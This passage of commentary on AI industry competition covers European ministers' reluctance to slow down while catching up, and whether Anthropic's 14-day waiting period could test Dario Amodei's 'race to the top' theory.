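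Countries and companies that are behind have less reason to follow a leader's delay, which is partly a chance for them to close the gap. When the European Union's digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, they called for global cooperation on AI safety. But Germany's minister said that Europe was still catching up with the frontier and that slowing down at its expense was not the best idea, according to Semblen.

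Amodei believes the race to the top has very strong but often implicit effects, like Adam Smith's invisible hand, and that people therefore underestimate them. He may be right, but this makes the theory difficult to test, because a rival influenced by Anthropic can look exactly like one that would have acted anyway. The 14-day waiting period is a fairer test than the delay because it is specific and easy to copy, and Anthropic adopted it before any law required it. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar wait in the next few months, also without a legal requirement, that would be real evidence for the theory.
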